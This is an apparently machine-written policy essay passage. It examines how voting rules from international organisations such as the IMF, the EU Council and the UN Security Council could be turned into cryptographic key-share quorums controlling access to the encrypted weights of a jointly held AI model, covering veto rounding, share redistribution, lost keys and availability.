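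The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, with narrow exceptions. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This is in effect a 2-of-2 rule, so either side can block a run, which suits a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training.

The same veto is less helpful when the limits need tightening. The technical body's director could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. If researchers found a way to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, either government could restore the old limit by withholding its approval of a lower one. Keeping the emergency limit in force until both governments voted to lift it would fit the treaty's purpose better, but both might refuse to sign a treaty that gave an official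 so much power.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added security processor that enforces rules on what the chip may do. States would need a procedure for updating those rules. They could require the consent of certain named approvers or hold a k-of-n vote, which uses the same arithmetic as a key-share quorum. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block an update alone. They propose a baseline set of rules as a fallback, so that the chips can remain usable and controlled if a vote fails. A project that shared encrypted weights could similarly let members keep using an older, safer model while they argued about a new one.

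Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that do not trust each other's hardware could pass everything through two processors, one designed by each bloc. The device could lock if the results differ. This would let each bloc check the other, but a fault in either processor could stop the chip, just as losing one share makes a 2-of-2 key useless.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving AGI development to companies and encouraging people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them. It argues that this would be more practical than an Intelsat-style organisation if AGI is close, because the companies already exist. Foreign shareholders could vote on how a company is run, but its home government would still have legal power over it. Shareholders' votes could not prevent expropriation, so the model includes measures to reduce that risk.

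In February 2026 MacAskill suggested a convention to draft treaties on AI and its consequences. Countries would earn the right to send delegates by verifiably pausing AI development (MacAskill 2026, *Idea*). The United States would have no veto based on investment in such a convention, but it could still stay away by refusing to pause.

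## How common these thresholds are, and why states choose them

Proposals for AI projects borrow from a few famous organisations, and not all of these have typical voting rules. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) coded the rules of 266 international organisations. Forethought rounds its figures to about 45 percent that decide ordinary questions by a majority of equal votes, 35 percent that require unanimity and 20 percent that use weighted voting. The IAEA is in the majority-vote group, the most common. The IMF and Intelsat use weighted voting, which is the least common of the three overall but normal among international banks. The dataset has no separate category for a veto held by a few named countries, as in the Security Council, or for the EU's double majority.

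### What the datasets count

Blake and Payton looked for every organisation founded between 1944 and 2005 that had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings of all members. They found the voting rule for 80 percent of these. They recorded only the rule each organisation's founders chose for regular business in its highest body, leaving out exceptional decisions such as admitting members. They put simple majorities and supermajorities in the same category.

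The IMF therefore counts as an organisation with weighted voting, and its 85 percent threshold does not appear. It is unclear how common such high thresholds are.

In the dataset, an organisation's function and number of founding members help predict its voting rule. Other things being equal, the predicted probability of weighted voting is 76 percentage points higher for a bank or fund and 30 points higher for an organisation that regulates a commodity. The probability of unanimity is 48 points higher for a security organisation. The chance of unanimity also falls with size, from about half with five founding members to about a quarter with fifteen and close to zero with more than forty.

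Blake and Payton count consensus as unanimity, which greatly affects how common unanimity appears. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded 219 organisations and kept the two apart. In her conference draft, unanimity is the least common rule, while more than 40 percent of organisations mainly use consensus. Consensus is the main rule in 27 percent of organisations founded between 1945 and 1989 and 60 percent of those founded between 1990 and 2012.

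Consensus means different things in different organisations. In the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation, any member can stop a decision by objecting. The International Renewable Energy Agency can declare a consensus even if two members object. At the IMF's Executive Board, the chair looks for a position that directors with enough votes would support, so consensus can amount to a weighted majority.

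Researchers disagree about who benefits from consensus. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that states favour it when they expect to lose formal votes. Richard Steinberg, whose work Gould discusses, thinks it lets powerful states pressure weaker ones in private while the result looks fair. Gould's own explanation is that politicians in democracies like to bargain without leaving a public record of their votes. These accounts are hard to tell apart at the World Trade Organization (WTO), because the United States is powerful, democratic and easily outnumbered there. Consensus often requires only that no government objects, so it is weak evidence that every government would actively contribute a key share.

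*International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) covers only 76 organisations but follows them year by year from 1950 to 2019. The project's coding guide, *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017), distinguishes six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the constitution, setting the budget, enforcing payment and making policy. According to *From Scoring to Aggregation* (2017), the majority threshold for joint decisions helps determine a score for "pooling", the degree to which states let a collective body decide for them. The dataset includes exceptional decisions that Blake and Payton omit, but its scores are harder to translate into voting rules.

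The coding guide also explains why a single threshold can mislead. The highest body of the World Intellectual Property Organization can change the organisation's constitution by a simple majority, but only after two older unions within the organisation have each approved the change by three-quarters. Coding only the final vote would make the constitution seem easy to change.

### Who can block in other jointly funded bodies

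When governments pay for something together, rich states tend to demand votes for their money and poor states tend to demand equality (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000, *Reconciling Power and Equality*). Selling votes at a fixed price favours the rich states. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026), a study of more than 60 organisations since 1920, calculates that voting power in the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to the size of their economies.

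The World Bank Group, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) tie each member's votes to the money it contributes. In the table, IBRD is the World Bank's main lending arm, IFC is its arm for investing in private companies, and IDA lends to the poorest countries. The vote shares are approximate.

| Body and decision | Threshold | Largest shares of the vote | Who can block alone |
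|---|---|---|---|
| IBRD: amending the treaty | 85% of votes and three-fifths of members | United States 16%, Japan 7%, China 6% | United States |
| IBRD: increasing capital | 75% of votes | The same | Nobody |
| IFC: increasing capital | 85% of votes | United States 16%, once other members have bought all the latest shares | United States |
| IDA: amending the treaty | 80% of votes and three-fifths of members | United States 10% | Nobody |
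| AIIB: major decisions | 75% of votes and two-thirds of members | China 26.5%, India 7.6% | China |
| ESM: normal loans | Everyone who votes, ignoring abstentions | Germany 27%, France 20%, Italy 18%, Spain 12% | Any member |
| ESM: emergency loans | 85% of votes cast | The same | Germany, France or Italy |

The International Finance Corporation's (IFC's) voting thresholds rose as the American share fell. In 1992, according to govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, Congress authorised the United States to vote for a million new IFC shares and buy a quarter of them. A member with exactly a quarter of the votes cannot block a decision that needs three-quarters. Later that year, Congress authorised changes to the IFC's treaty that would raise the threshold for capital increases from three-quarters to four-fifths, and for treaty amendments from four-fifths to 85 percent.

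A coronavirus relief law of March 2020 then authorised raising the threshold for capital increases to 85 percent as well. Under the same law, the IFC would convert past profits into 17 million shares and give the United States 22.2 percent of them, in line with its existing holding. The United States could also vote for issuing another 5.5 million shares, but the law did not authorise it to buy any. If other members bought them all, the American share of the vote would fall to about 16.4 percent, counting the older shares and basic votes. This would be too little to block a four-fifths majority but enough to block one of 85 percent. The law gives no reason for the new threshold, but it was almost certainly meant to preserve the American veto.

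The IBRD raised its threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 percent in 1989, when the US voting share was falling below 20 percent. The IMF's 85 percent threshold has a more complicated history, because European countries were the first to want it. At IDA, the threshold stayed at 80 percent and the United States lost its veto over amendments, so it has not protected that veto everywhere.

China can veto major decisions in the AIIB, including increasing the bank's capital, choosing its president and amending its treaty, but not most loans, which need only a majority of the votes cast. It could lose this veto if its share of the vote fell to 25 percent, and in 2015 a Chinese official suggested that new members would dilute its share over time. Membership has roughly doubled since then, but China's share of the vote has hardly changed, partly because most new members bought small stakes from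 shares that the bank had set aside.

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) lends to euro-area governments in financial trouble. Its members normally decide on loans by unanimity, so even the smallest country can block a rescue. But if the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that delay would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability, 85 percent of the votes cast is enough. Because those two institutions make that judgement, members cannot declare an emergency just to get around an opponent.

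This procedure takes the veto away from every member except the three largest. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws are constitutional, objected that the procedure could commit Estonia's money without the country's consent. In July 2012 the Estonian Supreme Court upheld the treaty by ten votes to nine. The majority accepted that the ESM had to be able to act in a crisis, even if this limited the Estonian parliament's control of the national budget.

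### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained the choice of threshold as a trade-off. A low threshold exposes each member to decisions that harm it, while a high one makes agreement slow and difficult. Close to unanimity, each member can also demand something in return for its consent. The best threshold minimises the total burden of harmful decisions and of reaching agreement, so it should be higher for decisions that could do a member great harm and lower when delay is damaging.

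Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same reasoning to states. They expect groups of similar countries to accept lower thresholds, because a member that shares the majority's interests has less to fear from losing a vote. They also think every existing voting system has serious flaws, because none combines efficient decisions with good protection for members.

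There is some evidence that requiring broad agreement makes organisations less effective. Sommerer and colleagues find that organisations in which states pool more authority perform better at making decisions. Forethought also cites a survey of about a thousand delegates to some fifty organisations. Delegates working under consensus rules tended to rate their organisation as worse at solving problems. However, the survey measures opinions, and organisations with harder problems may be more likely to adopt consensus rules.

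### Why an outvoted government would comply

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) starts from the fact that usually nobody can force a government to carry out a decision it voted against. In the paper's main model, a joint action works only if every member takes part.

Suppose nine governments vote on a series of projects that each give every member a benefit of 1. A project costs each government either 0.5, in which case it votes in favour, or 1.8, in which case it votes against. With six supporters, the supporters gain 3.0 and the three opponents lose 2.4, so the group is better off. With five supporters, the gain is 2.5 and the loss is 3.2. The best rule is therefore six of nine, if someone can enforce the result.

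Without enforcement, an outvoted government can stop the project and avoid a loss of 0.8 by refusing to take part. It complies only if future cooperation is worth more to it than that loss. If each government is equally likely to favour or oppose any project, the six-of-nine rule is worth about 0.033 per vote to each member, so a government would comply only if it valued the next decision at least 96 percent as much as the present one.

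If governments are less patient than this, Maggi and Morelli show that unanimity is the best rule that can work. In the example, only one project in 512 would then pass. Requiring seven or eight votes would not help, because outvoted governments would still sometimes lose just as much, and fewer useful projects would go ahead. The model therefore predicts either the ideal majority or unanimity, not a threshold between them.

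Patience here includes how often the organisation makes decisions and how long governments expect to remain members. An organisation that makes decisions often can rely more on majority votes, because a government that defects today risks losing many later benefits. Unanimity is more likely where decisions are rare and the stakes are high.

### How well the theories fit

Both theories predict that small groups and security organisations will use unanimity more often, so Blake and Payton's findings don't show which theory is right. The EU provides a better test, because its Court of Justice can fine governments that ignore EU law. Most of that law passes by qualified majority, while foreign policy, where the court has very little authority, mostly requires unanimity. This fits Maggi and Morelli's theory, but taxation does not, because governments insist on unanimity even though the court can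 enforce EU tax law. Buchanan and Tullock's explanation, that governments fear what they could lose by being outvoted, fits taxation better.

The ESM's emergency rule also fits Buchanan and Tullock's theory, since the threshold falls when delay would do more harm. Maggi and Morelli's theory can explain why the normal rule is unanimity. The ESM has lent to only three countries, so its lending decisions are rare, and they are expensive. Members may have to supply more capital if loans go bad, so a majority would depend on the cooperation of the members it outvoted. But the IBRD can also call for more capital from its members, and it approves loans by majority. It makes many more loans, and each is small compared with its members' budgets, which may account for the difference.

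Neither theory explains the IFC well. The harm from an unwanted capital increase did not obviously grow between 1992 and 2020, and outvoted members did not become harder to control. The threshold rose as the United States' share of the vote fell. Maggi and Morelli assume that members are alike and choose a rule before they know which side of future disputes they will be on. But the United States knew its share and could calculate which threshold would preserve its veto.

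Their paper suggests that when members are unequal, the best rule may give a veto only to powerful states, because they lose less if cooperation ends. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2022) extends the model to unequal members and finds that voting power often goes to a small group resembling a council. This makes the theory fit the Security Council and the AIIB better, but also makes it harder to distinguish from the simpler explanation that powerful states refuse to join without a veto.

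Weaker states bargain for protection too. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes two common forms, the right to block decisions and the right to leave. The IBRD, IFC, IDA and IMF all require unanimity to change their rules on withdrawal.

### An asset that a majority can unlock

If any six of nine governments can decrypt an AI model, they do not need the other three to comply, so Maggi and Morelli's usual argument for unanimity no longer applies. Maggi and Morelli also consider actions that can succeed without every member taking part. They find that if nobody can enforce a vote, the willing members go ahead once there are enough of them to make it worthwhile. A key-share quorum would give such a coalition the technical means to act.

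In that version of the model, members that stay out gain nothing and lose nothing. But an unlocked AI model could harm governments that stay out, for example if the others used it for cyberattacks. Buchanan and Tullock's theory includes this kind of harm and predicts a high threshold for release, because an outvoted government could not protect itself by refusing to cooperate. Each government would want a threshold high enough that it and the allies it trusts could block release, and the strongest would probably ask for a veto.

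The three outvoted governments could still withhold money or chips, but this would restrain the other six only while they needed them. Leaving the project would protect a country from future decisions but would not lock the weights again.

Together, the two theories therefore imply that a majority rule would be easier to carry out for encrypted weights than for most international decisions, but that governments would be less willing to accept it for the same reason.

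### The rules that states rejected

All this evidence comes from rules that states accepted. Blake and Payton record the rule at an organisation's founding, so their dataset can include short-lived organisations, but it leaves out proposals that collapsed in negotiations, such as the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

The International Trade Organization is another missing case. Governments agreed its charter in 1948, which gave each member one vote, but the US Congress never approved it. Forethought attributes the failure to Western powers not having extra votes, though American critics had several other objections. Western governments traded instead under a looser agreement that was easier to leave. When they wanted stricter rules in the 1990s, the largest traders withdrew from that agreement and founded the WTO. Other countries had to join on the new terms or lose their existing benefits,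 so countries may accept a rule more because they lack alternatives than because they approve of it.

Some organisations form without an important state. The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A revised agreement in 1994 divided its council into groups of states with different interests, so that a majority in any one group could block a decision. The Clinton administration signed the revised agreement, but the Senate never approved it, so Forethought's explanation that the United States refused to join because it wanted weighted voting is too simple. The United States has remained outside, and in 2025 its government began considering applications to mine under American law. In a dataset, the Authority's voting rule counts as adopted even though it does not bind one of the countries best able to act alone.

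This selection affects how far the percentages apply to AI. Majority voting is common partly because many organisations have limited powers, so states can tolerate losing a vote. Its frequency does not show that governments would accept majority rule for something they considered vital to their security. Vetoes are common in powerful organisations partly because strong states would not have joined without one, so their frequency is not evidence that a veto makes an organisation work better.

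The datasets also miss agreements that never created a formal organisation. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, a month before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and gave up its veto in 1948. This was a 2-of-2 rule for a decisive new weapon, but Blake and Payton's dataset would exclude it because it had only two parties. The agreement could not physically stop the United States, which had the bombs and could have used them without British help.

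## Writing the voting rules as key-share quorums

If the atomic bombs of 1945 had needed a key split between the United States and Britain, neither country could have used them without the other's consent, as the Quebec Agreement required. Larger groups could enforce their voting rules in the same way if they can turn the rules into key shares. This can be done exactly for the Security Council's voting rules, the EU's qualified majority and the IMF's 85 percent majority, but not for the IAEA's rules, because its majorities depend on how many members vote.

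### Which rules can become keys

In 1987 the cryptographers Ito, Saito and Nishizeki proved that secret sharing can reproduce any rule in which adding members never turns a winning group into a losing one. Benaloh and Leichter (1990) presented a simpler method in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*. Whoever sets up the scheme writes the rule as a formula using only AND, OR and "at least m of n", then splits the key by following the formula.

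Suppose states A and B are allies, C and D are allies, and either pair may unlock a model. The formula is (A AND B) OR (C AND D). Let the key again be 7, with arithmetic modulo 17. The OR means that the key is split separately for each pair. The AND means that the two members of a pair get random numbers that add up to the key. A and B might get 11 and 13, which add up to 24 and leave 7 after division by 17. C and D might get 2 and 5. If A and C combine their numbers, they learn nothing about the key, because the two pairs of numbers were chosen independently.

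No weighted vote can let allies A and B unlock the model together, and allies C and D do the same, while blocking every pair drawn from both alliances. If A and B together reach the threshold, one of them must have at least half the required votes, and the same is true of C and D. Those two members could then unlock the model together.

Members get one share for each place where they appear in the formula, so a short formula keeps the number of shares small. Most possible rules have no short formula. According to *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023), the best known method for an arbitrary rule needs shares whose size grows as 2^(0.585n) for n members, so each new member makes them about 1.5 times as large. With 191 members, the shares would be too large to use. But treaty rules can be stated briefly, and their formulas are short too.

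| Rule | Formula for the key |
|---|---|
| Security Council, as the Charter is worded | All 5 permanent members AND 4 of the 10 elected members |
| Security Council, allowing abstentions | No objection from any of the 5 permanent members AND 9 of 15 votes |
| EU qualified majority | (15 of 27 members AND 65% of the population) OR 24 of 27 members |
| IMF, 85 percent majority | The United States AND about 82% of the other members' votes |
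| IMF, amending the Articles | The same AND 115 of 191 members |
| Intelsat from 1973 | (4 governors AND two-thirds of the votes) OR all governors but three |
| IAEA, simple majority | No exact formula; 18 of 35 comes closest |

### The Security Council in 45 shares

The Security Council's rule also works as a single weighted quorum. Each permanent member gets 7 shares, each elected member gets 1, and unlocking the weights takes 39 of the 45 shares. The permanent members have 35 shares, so they need four elected members to join them. If one permanent member refuses, the other members have only 38 shares, which is one too few.

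Seven is the smallest number of shares per permanent member that works. With 6 each, the threshold would be 34, and four permanent members could reach it with all ten elected members, without the fifth. *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (Ley and Merkert, 2026) gives an equivalent version with 10 shares for each permanent member and a threshold of 54.

Of the 32,768 possible groups of members, 848, or 2.6 percent, can unlock the key. A 9-of-15 quorum without vetoes, like the Council's rule for procedural decisions, would let 9,949 groups, or 30 percent, unlock it.

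The formula in the table gives the same result with one share per member. The key is the sum of six random numbers. Each of the five permanent members holds one number, and the ten elected members share the sixth under a 4-of-10 scheme.

Both versions treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, which the Council stopped doing in 1946. To allow abstentions, each permanent member needs two shares, one for voting and one for showing that it does not object. All fifteen members would then share the sixth number under a 9-of-15 scheme. A permanent member could abstain by submitting its non-objection share and withholding its voting share.

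A permanent member would still have to take part. In 1950 the UN Security Council acted on Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting it, but under this scheme the boycott would have blocked use of the key.

### Two routes to an EU majority

An EU law can also pass without the normal double majority if any 24 members vote for it, whatever their combined population, because a blocking minority needs at least four members.

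Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, explain why no single set of weights can express the Council's voting rule. They look for two winning groups that would both lose if they exchanged certain members. Using approximate 2025 populations, we can find such an exchange among today's 27 members. Italy moves from group 2 to group 1, while Czechia and Portugal move from group 1 to group 2.

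| | Members missing | Members in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 before | Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 53% | Passes |
| Group 2 before | Spain, Poland, Romania, Czechia, Portugal | 22 | 72% | Passes |
| Group 1 after | Germany, France, Czechia, Portugal | 23 | 61% | Fails |
| Group 2 after | Spain, Poland, Romania, Italy | 23 | 64% | Fails |

The exchange does not change the combined weight of the two groups, whatever weights the countries have. If both groups reached the threshold before the exchange, their combined weight was at least twice the threshold, so they cannot both fall below it afterwards.

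Mathematicians measure how far a rule is from a weighted vote by counting how many weighted votes a proposal would have to win at once. For the Council with 28 members and the populations of 2014, Kurz and Napel showed that this number was between 7 and 13,368, and challenged others to find it. *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (Chen, Cheung and Ng, 2019) cut the upper limit to about two dozen. In November 2026 Ley and Merkert showed that the number is eight, which they believe is the highest for any major political institution.

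Nearly all of this complexity comes from the requirement that a blocking minority have four members. In 2014 more than 30 million groups of countries could pass a law, and only ten of them relied on that requirement. Without it, two weighted votes would have been enough to express the voting rule.

Kurz and Napel also proved that a formula allowing OR needs only three conditions. Whoever sets up the scheme shares the key twice, first under an ordinary 24-of-27 scheme. The second time, they split the key into two numbers, share one under a 15-of-27 scheme and share the other in proportion to population.

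The population condition requires the most shares. Kurz and Napel calculated the smallest whole-number weights that reproduce it exactly for 2014. They add up to 29,265,662, with 4,659,052 for Germany and 24,535 for Malta. With one 32-byte share per unit of weight, Germany's shares would take up about 150 megabytes, which is easy to store, but each use of the key would involve at least 19 million shares. The Council also updates its population figures every year, so members would regularly need new shares.

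### Majorities of those voting

The IAEA's Board counts only yes and no votes, so the number of yes votes needed for a simple majority varies. It takes 13 if 24 governors vote yes or no, and 18 if all 35 do.

Setting the threshold between 13 and 18 would not solve the problem. Suppose a resolution passes with 13 governors voting yes and 11 voting no. If two more governors arrive and vote no, the vote is tied and the resolution fails, even though the same 13 governors still support it. The theorem does not apply because adding members has turned a winning group into a losing one. In a key-share scheme, the 13 supporters could still use their shares after the two opponents arrived.

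A 13-of-35 quorum would let 13 governments unlock the key even if the other 22 objected. An 18-of-35 quorum is safer but makes every absence and abstention count as a refusal. The four recent resolutions on Iran would still have passed, since each had at least 19 votes. But the equivalent quorum for choosing a Director General would be 24-of-35, and Yukiya Amano, who won in July 2009 with 23 votes, would have been one vote short.

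Cryptographers have designed schemes in which a member can submit a "no" share that spoils the attempt to recover the key. This works only if everyone's shares go into the same machine, because supporters with enough shares could otherwise use another machine and leave the opponents out. The IMF's ordinary decisions, which need a majority of the votes cast, raise the same difficulty.

### How rounding can destroy a veto

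The IMF's 85 percent majority is easier to write as a quorum because it is a share of all votes, including those of absent members. An exact translation would give each member one key share per vote, or about five million shares in total. Members would probably want fewer shares, and rounding could then change who has a veto.

| Total shares | United States | All other members | Threshold (85%, rounded up) | American veto? |
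|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 84 | 85 | Yes |
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 17 | No |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 9 | Yes |

The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, which would entitle it to 3.3 of 20 shares. Rounding this down to 3 leaves the other members with 17, exactly the number they need to act without it. With 10 shares, its entitlement of 1.65 rounds up to 2, which restores its veto.

The 10-share version has a different fault because Japan and China, with one share each, could together block any decision. In the real IMF they have only about 12 percent of the votes between them, and blocking takes 15 percent. Using more shares does not always give a better result, so negotiators would have to test every proposed table of shares against the groups they care about.

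One solution is to handle the American veto separately from the voting weights. No group can reach 85 percent of the votes without the United States, so the rule is the same as requiring American consent and about 82 percent of the other members' votes. If the key is the sum of two numbers, the United States can hold the first and the other members can share the second in proportion to their votes. Rounding could then never remove the American veto. However, the veto would also survive a fall in the American share of the votes that would end it under the IMF's present rule, and other members would have good reason to object to that.

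A government can divide its own share of the key further. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons considers treaty-controlled actions in which each nation has its own control team and no nation can stand in for another. Each nation decides how many of its team must agree before it contributes its part of the key. The United States could split its share between the Treasury and Congress, so that cryptography would enforce a requirement for congressional approval like the one that applies to IMF quotas.

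Making a key the sum of two separately shared numbers can also match it to a double majority. In MacAskill's plan, six of the nine founders could decrypt the model even after losing a vote. If six founders were needed to recover one number and two-thirds of the voting weight to recover the other, the same groups could pass a decision and carry it out. But the smaller founders could no longer decrypt the model if the United States refused to take part.

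### Reducing the number of shares safely

Most research on reducing weights comes from cryptocurrencies, where a participant's influence often depends on how much money it has in the system. Zinovyev notes in *Weight Reduction in Distributed Protocols* that these weights can be as large as 2^64, far too large to give out one share per unit of weight.

*Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) describes a method for replacing large weights with small numbers of shares, with a guaranteed limit on the damage from rounding. For example, it can ensure that any group with less than a third of the weight gets less than half of the shares. In a test on the cryptocurrency Aptos, 27 shares were enough to guarantee this for 104 participants with a combined weight of 847 million.

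An 85 percent rule must prevent small groups from unlocking the key and ensure that large ones always can. Tonkikh and Freitas prove a bound for this case too. For the IMF's 191 members, it means that about 2,600 shares are enough to give every group with over 86 percent of the votes more shares than any group with under 84 percent. Members could then set the threshold between those two share counts. The United States would keep its veto, because the other members together have only 83.51 percent of the votes. Whether a group with between 84 and 86 percent could unlock the key would depend on rounding.

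Tonkikh and Freitas also describe how to restore an exact threshold by voting first. Each holder announces its vote, and honest holders contribute their shares only once the votes in favour carry enough of the original weight. The same procedure could handle the IAEA's majorities, since holders could also count the votes against. But it relies on holders respecting the count, because a group with enough shares could skip the vote and use the key.

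Zinovyev improved Swiper and found that one version came extremely close to the smallest possible number of shares on real cryptocurrency data. All known versions can still do much worse on unusual sets of weights. This matters little for a treaty, because governments can check a table for a few dozen members before they sign.

Farràs and Guiot, in *Revisiting Beimel-Weinreb Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes*, instead keep the exact voting weights and make each holder's share small by publishing additional data that anyone may read. Unlike in Shamir's scheme, secrecy then depends on limits to an attacker's computing power. This is a reasonable tradeoff here, since the encryption of the model's weights depends on similar limits.

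Governments would also want proof that their shares are genuine, because a faulty share might go unnoticed until they needed it. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) adds such proof to a weighted scheme without requiring holders to trust whoever set it up.

The simplest way for a new AI project to avoid rounding is to write the table of key shares into the treaty and make it the voting rule, much as the Treaty of Nice fixed each EU member's votes. Negotiators would then argue about whole shares from the start, and no member would accidentally lose a veto through rounding.

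### Thresholds that courts cannot reinterpret

Lawyers and diplomats have often changed what a voting rule means without amending it, as they did with abstentions in the Security Council. A key-share quorum can't be reinterpreted this way, because the key can't be reconstructed without every essential share, whatever a court decides.

This protects members from having the rule changed against their will, but it also preserves rights that have lapsed. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. If the seat had come with a key share, the government in Taiwan could have kept the share, and with it a veto over the key. The IAEA can suspend the vote of a member that has not paid its contributions, but it could not suspend a key share that the member already held.

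Members can change the rule by issuing new shares. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) examines how to pass a key to new holders under a new rule. The holders who redistribute the key must together be able to unlock it under the old rule.

Lowering a threshold is much easier than raising it, because old shares keep working. To lower it from 6-of-9 to 5-of-9, any six holders can issue new shares. To raise it from 5-of-9 to 6-of-9, at least five of the nine must also destroy their old shares, because any five who kept them could still reconstruct the key. Holders can't prove that they destroyed every copy of their shares. Members could instead encrypt the weights under a new key, but they would have to find and destroy every copy of the weights encrypted under the old one.

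The EU's change to the freeze on Russia's reserves would have been especially difficult to make with key shares. Under the original 1-of-27 rule, each member would have had the whole key, and no regulation could have erased all 27 copies.

### Unlocking in secret

The Security Council votes in public, and every IAEA member sees the result of even a secret ballot. But with plain secret sharing, six of nine governments could combine their shares on a single computer without telling the other three. If they decrypted the weights and copied them, no later vote could undo the copying. The Security Council, by contrast, restored sanctions on Iran almost ten years after lifting them.

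The most important way to make secret use harder is to keep each share inside a tamper-resistant device that takes part in threshold decryption but never reveals the share. The devices could be built to work only with machines in an approved data centre and to record every request in a log that all members can read. Governments that wanted to unlock the model secretly would first have to break into enough devices to reach the threshold.

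The devices could also wait before responding. A thirty-day delay, like the one in the Iran snapback, would give opponents time to bargain or protect themselves. That would be far too long in an emergency, so members might allow a larger group to act sooner. For example, any six members could act after thirty days, or all nine immediately. A formula with OR can express the two quorums, and the devices would enforce the delay.

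Renewing the shares at regular intervals protects against gradual theft. If a thief copies two shares this year and four next year, the six cannot reconstruct the key, because the holders replaced the old set in between. This again assumes that holders destroy the old shares. Renewal does not protect against six holders who agree to use their current shares.

Traceable secret sharing is meant to identify holders who leak their shares. If corrupt holders build a device that contains their shares and recovers the key for anyone who supplies the missing ones, an investigator who obtains the device can identify at least one of them. Farràs and Guiot (2025) extend this from simple thresholds to general access structures, so it could apply to rules like the EU's. It might deter a government from selling its share, but it can only identify the culprit after the sale.

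Monitored hardware also makes members depend on whoever designs and inspects the devices. A flaw known to one government could let it extract several shares. Members could limit this risk by using devices from different manufacturers. They would still have to inspect the data centres, because the model's weights are readable there while it runs.

### Lost shares and absent governments

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of academic cryptographers, had to annul an election because one of its three trustees had lost his key. The association's explanation, included in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, was that decryption required all three trustees so that no two could collude. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater danger than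 locking themselves out. Turner reports that the association responded by adopting a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees.

The IACR could repeat its election, but if a veto holder lost its share of a key to model weights, the weights would stay locked unless someone had kept another copy or the members trained the model again. Issuing new shares would not help, because that also requires the missing share.

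The members would therefore need a recovery rule from the start. The veto-holder is safest keeping backups at home, perhaps divided among several of its own institutions. If the other members hold the backup, they can use it to override the veto, since they cannot tell whether a share is lost or its owner is only pretending to have lost it.

A possible compromise uses the scheme Simmons designed for military commands. Officers receive their shares in advance, but even if all the officers collude, they can't use the shares until a superior sends one more piece of information. In an AI project, the other members could hold such shares as backups while a neutral body kept the activating piece. That body would announce a recovery publicly and wait, and the veto-holder could stop the recovery by proving it still had its own share. The veto would then depend on the neutral body's honesty as well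 as on cryptography.

Temporary absences can also make a key unusable. Suppose each holder is available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. A 5-of-5 key needs all five holders, so it works 77.4 percent of the time (0.95⁵). A 6-of-9 key can tolerate up to three absences, so it works 99.94 percent of the time.

| Rule | Chance that enough holders are available | Expected time locked per year |
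|---|---|---|
| 9-of-9 | 63.0% | 135 days |
| 5-of-5 | 77.4% | 83 days |
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 52 days |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 2.6 days |
| 6-of-9 | 99.94% | 6 hours |

The Security Council's rule would be available no more often than a 5-of-5 rule, because it requires all five permanent members. The four others it needs, out of the remaining ten, would almost always be available. Any rule with even one veto-holder would be available at most 95 percent of the time.

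The figure for 6-of-9 is too optimistic, because governments do not become unavailable independently. In 2020, travel bans threatened to keep the holders of the internet's root key at home all at once. A fault in a widely used device could disable several shares on the same day. Allies also tend to refuse together, as Russia and China often have in the Security Council. If a dispute led four allied founders to withhold their shares together 1 percent of the time, in addition to ordinary absences, a 6-of-9 key would be locked for almost four days a year instead of six hours. The key's reliability therefore depends less on individual absences than on whether any four founders are likely to refuse for the same reason.
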